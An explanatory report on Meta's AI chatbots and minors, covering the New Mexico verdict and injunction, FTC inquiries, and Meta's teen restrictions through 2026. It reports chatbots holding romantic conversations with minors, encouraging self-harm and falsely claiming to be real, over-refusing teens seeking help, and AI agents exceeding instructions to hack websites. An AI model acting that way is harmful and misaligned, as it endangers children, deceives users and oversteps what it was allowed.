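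The messages also bear on the origin of the "romantic or sensual" rule. According to employees in early 2024, Zuckerberg's position was that romance should be allowed for some minors and explicit sex ruled out for at least the younger ones. The Content Risk Standards later included a similar rule. Meta told Reuters in August 2025 that the passages were "erroneous", and according to Engadget a representative described them at the time as hypotheticals rather than policy. Both explanations are harder to believe if staff had been building romance chatbots for under-18s in March 2024. The published messages don't show that Zuckerberg saw or approved the rulebook, but they support the account of the unnamed employees who had told the Wall Street Journal that he found the team too cautious.

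### The verdict and the judge's order

A jury heard the first stage of the trial from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second stage without a jury in May, to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. He ruled on 6 August that they were, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to address the harm. Ortutay and Yu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that $420 million of this will pay for treatment for young people. The New Mexico Legislature's briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* gives the state's total award as $942 million.

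Chatbots had little to do with either sum. The court had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used Meta's platform because the company had not properly informed them of its alleged risks, or who would not have used it had they known. Biedscheid's account of the verdict in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, does not mention chatbots, and none of the fund's five spending categories concerns them.

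The jury may still have heard about Meta's chatbots. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for the state in February, cited internal Meta tests in which the chatbots violated content policies up to 67 percent of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. But Biedscheid quotes McCoy's testimony only on addictive design and does not repeat the figure, so it is unclear whether McCoy presented it to the jury.

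Chatbots take up only four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs, but they affected what Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to do. He relied on testimony in May from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots for sexualised interactions. He also found Meta's defence inconsistent, because the company had spent considerable time arguing that teenagers work to get around its safety tools and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid thought such misuse was to be expected.

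Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with someone under 18. The first ban covers the conversations that the rulebook had permitted, and the second covers the product that Sinha had objected to in January 2024. However, the judgment does not mention the Content Risk Standards or the Reuters articles. Biedscheid based his reasoning on chatbots on Levine's testimony and Meta's arguments in court.

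The order has large gaps. It applies only in New Mexico, and PBS reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing the measures and planned to appeal. Biedscheid limited his orders to Facebook and Instagram because WhatsApp does not recommend strangers or harmful content to adolescents. That distinction is sensible in a case about predators, but it doesn't apply to chatbots, and people can also use Meta AI on WhatsApp. He also refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor. Instead, Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year for five years, a period that will pause during any appeal if the company posts a bond.

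Biedscheid rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state's claim concerned the design of Meta's platforms rather than content that other people had posted. He did not separately consider who authors a chatbot's replies, the question Wyden and Cox had raised, so the case did not settle whether Section 230 protects those replies.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

The Federal Trade Commission sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI on 11 September 2025, four weeks after the rulebook story, according to the FTC's announcement. The vote was 3-0. The commission had only three members because President Trump had removed its two Democrats earlier in the year (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

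The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without a specific law enforcement purpose. The companies had to answer within 45 days of receiving the order, according to PPC Land. The FTC asked how they make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce their own age limits, and use what people tell the chatbots. It also asked how they comply with its rule on children's online privacy, which requires parental consent before a service collects personal information from children under 13.

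*Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) lists some of the commission's more specific questions: which characters are most popular in each age group, how long each group spends with them, and how common sexually themed interactions between chatbots and minors are. The companies hold the records that might answer the last question.

A 6(b) study usually ends in a public report, which lawmakers and the commission can draw on later. It cannot itself end in a fine or a finding that a company broke the law. If the answers pointed to a violation, the FTC would have to pursue it separately. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2025) wrote that if later, targeted inquiries showed a violation, the commission "should not hesitate to act".

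The commissioners' statements suggest that the Reuters stories were one of several influences on the study. Meador is the only commissioner who cites them. He accurately quotes the rulebook's "romantic or sensual" line in a passage on Meta's guidance. But he opens with the suicide of Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier, and he also cites the Washington Post and Horwitz's article in the Wall Street Journal. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, mentions no reporting in the announcement. He talks about protecting children while keeping the United States ahead in AI.

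Holyoak cites Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article and a Washington Post story from May, but not Reuters. She says such reports led her to urge the commission to conduct a 6(b) study, and she cites two of her speeches, from 22 April and 4 June 2025, as evidence. The first speech came four days before the Wall Street Journal article and nearly four months before the rulebook story, so a study was under discussion at the FTC before Reuters published anything about Meta's chatbots. The rulebook gave the commissioners a stronger reason to approve the study and may have sped up their decision, but by September the Raine case had probably influenced them at least as much.

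The FTC gave no date for finishing the study. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a report or brought a case based on the companies' answers. Such studies can take years. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

### A separate investigation in 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. This investigation is separate from the chatbot study, although both involve OpenAI. The agency opened it in 2026 and was still preparing its demands for information, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). A senior official described the investigation to Reuters as industry-wide (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

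The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic also appears to concern a different danger. The Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports it alongside disclosures that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. The article doesn't mention Meta or companion chatbots, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined to comment further.

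## How Meta changed its chatbots for teens

Meta changed its chatbots without waiting for a court or regulator to act. It had already removed the passages on romance with children from its rulebook when, on 29 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters story, it announced the first of a series of restrictions for teenagers. Meta counts users as teens if they have given a birth date that makes them 13 to 17, or if its software identifies them as probably that age. Teens kept access to the Meta AI assistant through all of these changes.

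| Date | Change | Teens covered | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Meta trains its chatbots to avoid romance, self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, and offers fewer AI characters | All | Meta AI and a limited set of characters |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls over AI characters | Those whose parents supervise their accounts | Parents cannot turn off Meta AI |
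| 23 January 2026 | Meta announces a pause on AI characters | All, worldwide | Meta AI |
| April 2026 | Parents can see the topics of Meta AI chats | Supervised teens on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram | Parents cannot read the chats |
| July 2026 | Meta alerts parents to signs of suicide or self-harm | Supervised teens on Instagram, in four countries at first | No alerts about romantic chats |
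| 5 October 2026 | Supervision reaches the separate Meta AI app | Supervised teens | Parents still see topics only |

### The interim changes of August 2025

Meta told the technology site TechCrunch that it would train its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or "potentially inappropriate romantic conversations" (Zeff, 2025). The company called these changes interim and said longer-lasting ones would follow. Teens also lost access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" and could chat only with ones focused on education and creativity, according to The Decoder (2025).

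In retraining, people judge sample replies against the company's standards, and the model learns to favour replies that pass. A stricter standard can teach the model to refuse requests it once accepted, but it may still fail to refuse some of them, as the Wall Street Journal's tests had shown. Withdrawing a character from the app is cruder but more dependable, because teenagers can no longer role-play with it. However, this does not change how the assistant responds.

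Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway acknowledged to TechCrunch that the company had previously allowed its chatbots to discuss these subjects with teens, within limits it considered appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with Andy Stone's statement two weeks earlier that the rulebook's passages on romance with children were erroneous. Otway may have meant milder conversations than the rulebook's examples, but if Meta considered any romantic talk with teens appropriate, the rulebook reflected its policy at least in part.

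Common Sense Media had found that Meta AI engaged with teens who expressed harmful thoughts but often replied "Sorry, I can't help" to those who asked for healthy support. Simply training the chatbot to refuse more often when teens bring up self-harm could lead it to turn away more of those seeking support.

Meta's later descriptions of the rule are less absolute. In October 2025 it said its characters would avoid "age-inappropriate" discussions of self-harm and point teens to expert help where appropriate. By July 2026 it was using clinicians' feedback so that Meta AI would acknowledge a teenager's feelings and not end the conversation too abruptly. Its wording on romance became stricter. Meta at first ruled out only "potentially inappropriate" romantic conversations, but in July 2026 it said it trained Meta AI not to have any sexual or romantic conversations with teens.

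### Parental controls and the pause on characters

On 17 October 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced controls for parents in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). They promised to let parents turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters entirely, block particular characters, and see what topics their teens discussed with the characters and with Meta AI, the company's assistant. Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, that parents would not be able to turn off the assistant.

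Meta planned to introduce the controls on Instagram early in 2026, starting in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Parents could already see whether their teens were chatting with AI characters and limit total time on the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta employees wrote in 2024 that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. If they were right, the announcement was a reversal.

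Meta changed course before it had released the controls over characters. On 23 January 2026 it said that teens worldwide would lose access to all existing AI characters "in the coming weeks", until a new version was ready. The pause covered users who had given a teen's birth date and those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teens. It went further than the October plan in that it didn't depend on a parent setting anything up, but it fell well short of Senator Markey's request that Meta bar minors from all its chatbots.

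Meta told TechCrunch that it was not abandoning characters for teens. The new ones would give age-appropriate responses and stick to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026). Meta said in October that it had already limited teens' characters to these subjects, so the main difference may be the parental controls.

As of early December 2026, more than ten months after announcing a "temporary" pause, Meta does not appear to have released the new characters. The promised controls for turning off or blocking characters were due to arrive with them, so parents also still seem to be waiting for those.

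### What parents can see

Meta has delivered only the part of its October plan that concerns the assistant. In April 2026 it added an "Insights" tab to its supervision tools, which lists the topics a teen has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) gives examples of the labels. A parent might tap "Health and Wellbeing" to find fitness, physical health or mental health, or "Lifestyle" to find fashion, food or holidays. A topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer the question.

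Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that parents see at most ten topics at a time, without the teen's messages or the chatbot's replies, and that teens can see the same list. This protects some of a teenager's privacy but makes the tool a poor check on the chatbot. A parent can learn that a teen asked about mental health, but not whether Meta AI gave dangerous advice. None of Meta's example labels mentions romance or relationships, so it is unclear what a parent would see if the chatbot drifted into romantic role-play.

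The tool also reaches only families that use parental supervision. Meta said the number of American teens enrolled had more than doubled in a year, but did not say how many there were. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objected that such tools make parents rather than the platform responsible for safety, according to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*. The criticism is fair for a product that parents cannot switch off.

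In July 2026 Meta began alerting supervising parents when a teen's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A separate AI system flags such conversations, including those with subtle references, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. Meta also alerts parents when the teen's intent is ambiguous. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) acknowledges that some parents will receive alerts when there is no real cause for concern.

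The alerts started on Instagram in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. It was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teen appeared to be at imminent risk of suicide. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reported on 29 October that Meta was extending a related alert, about such searches, from Instagram to Facebook.

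The July changes also let parents choose a stricter setting called Limited Content, which makes Meta AI decline a wider range of requests. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta brought this setting and the list of topics to its standalone Meta AI app on 5 October. Until then, a supervised teen could have asked the assistant a question in that app without Meta showing the topic to a parent. The new tools are available worldwide, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

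### Finding the teens who say they are adults

All these protections depend on Meta knowing which users are teens. Children can easily register with a false birth date, so Meta uses age prediction software, which is meant to identify accounts whose owners are likely to be under 18. Meta then applies the teen restrictions to those accounts, whatever birth date the user gave. The software can mistakenly leave a teenager with the adult version of the chatbot or restrict an adult.

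In August 2026, Meta agreed to strengthen the technology that identifies users aged 13 to 17, which determines who gets the restricted chatbot. The commitment was part of a settlement with more than 50 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. The settlement is mainly about social media and includes a default two-hour daily limit for teens on Facebook and Instagram. The protections listed in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) include none specifically for chatbots. Meta will pay about $18 billion over ten years, although roughly $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making their own payments.

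Meta also argued that app stores should have to give developers users' verified ages. That would help Meta find teens who use several apps, but shift much of the work of verifying ages to companies such as Apple and Google.

On 9 November 2026, MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026) reported that Meta was extending its age detection worldwide and would move suspected teens into teen accounts. If the technology had not previously covered every country, some teens who had registered with adult birth dates could have kept their AI characters, making the January pause less complete than its "global" label implied.

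### Evidence on whether the safeguards work

The best-known independent assessment of Meta AI came out on 28 August 2025, one day too early to test the changes. The risk assessment, by Common Sense Media (2025), recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. It found that the chatbots readily promoted suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and misled teens by claiming to be real. Some said they had seen a teen "in the hallway" or described having a family. The assistant's memory could make matters worse by repeatedly bringing up details such as an extreme weight-loss goal.

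These findings are a baseline for judging the later changes, but no widely known independent study appears to have repeated the tests on the retrained chatbots. If the expert who testified in New Mexico in May 2026 about sexualised misuse was describing the chatbots as they were then, such misuse was still possible after nine months of restrictions. His testimony does not show how often it happened.

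Meta has provided little evidence about how often its chatbots fail. More than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health reviewed Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, but Meta did not say what share they judged appropriate. News outlets reported in June 2026 that Meta contractors had posed as teens to test rival companies' chatbots. Testers could use the same method on Meta's products, and the results would be more useful to parents than another description of how Meta designs its chatbots.

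Meta does not appear to have published its revised rulebook, and its later announcements about teens and AI describe the rules only in general terms. The main standard is that Meta AI should not give teenagers responses that would feel out of place in a film suitable for ages 13 and over. Meta later added a note that the Motion Picture Association, whose public guidelines inspired the comparison, did not endorse or approve its settings.

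The comparison also doesn't fit the problem Reuters exposed well. Many films for 13-year-olds contain romance, but watching characters flirt is different from having a chatbot flirt with you. Meta's separate statement that it trains the assistant not to have romantic conversations with teens is clearer, but without the worked examples, outsiders cannot tell which replies Meta now counts as friendly and which as romantic.

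### Why Meta acted when it did

The August 2025 changes are the most closely connected to Reuters' reporting. They came 15 days after the rulebook story, and Zeff described them as following an investigative report on Meta's lack of safeguards for minors. The new ban on romantic conversations addressed what that story had revealed.

The Reuters story on the rulebook does less to explain the rest of the list, since it was not about teenagers and suicide or eating disorders, but other news that month was. The Washington Post had reported that Meta's chatbots coached teen accounts on suicide and that one planned a joint suicide, according to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*. Adam Raine's parents had also just sued OpenAI over their son's death.

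OpenAI announced its own changes for teens in distress a few days after Meta did, according to *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots*, an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets. Both companies were probably reacting to the same alarm about suicide, though Meta was also under pressure over its chatbots' romantic conversations with teens. Meta gave a milder reason, calling its new guardrails "an extra precaution", according to Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm*.

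Mosseri and Wang explained the October controls by citing parents' concerns about whom their teens interact with, what they see and whether they spend their time well. Parents presumably had the same concerns in 2024, when Meta's staff were arguing for a way to turn the chatbots off. The difference by October 2025 was outside pressure, including the Senate investigation and the FTC's orders.

When Meta paused teens' access to its characters in January, it said it was building a new version and wanted the promised parental controls to apply to that version. This is a sensible reason not to build controls for the old characters, but it does not explain why teens had to lose access to them in the meantime, unless Meta thought they were unsuitable without the controls.

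The trials better explain the date. Meta announced the pause ten days before the New Mexico trial opened, as Oreskovic (2026) pointed out in Fortune. Storyboard18's *No more AI friends as Meta blocks teen access to AI characters* noted that Meta was also preparing for a trial in Los Angeles, alongside TikTok and YouTube, over claims that their apps had harmed children. Three days after the announcement, the internal messages about Zuckerberg and romance chatbots became public in New Mexico. Meta's lawyers would have known that the state had such messages, and defending the company would have been awkward while teens could still use the characters.

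This evidence is circumstantial, and Meta has not said that the trials influenced its decision. OpenAI introduced age checks in the same week, so Meta may also have wanted to keep up with a competitor. That seems a weaker explanation, because Meta withdrew a product from one group entirely instead of just sorting users into groups, as age checks do. The Reuters reporting could still have mattered indirectly if it led New Mexico to ask for the chatbot records, which seems plausible.

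By the summer of 2026, Meta's legal position had become much worse. Meta introduced the self-harm alerts after the New Mexico verdict, but it had been developing them since at least April, and they addressed suicide rather than romance. Only the improvements to age detection have a documented legal cause, because Meta agreed to them in the August settlement. That settlement applies only in participating US states and territories, so it did not require Meta to expand age detection worldwide in November.
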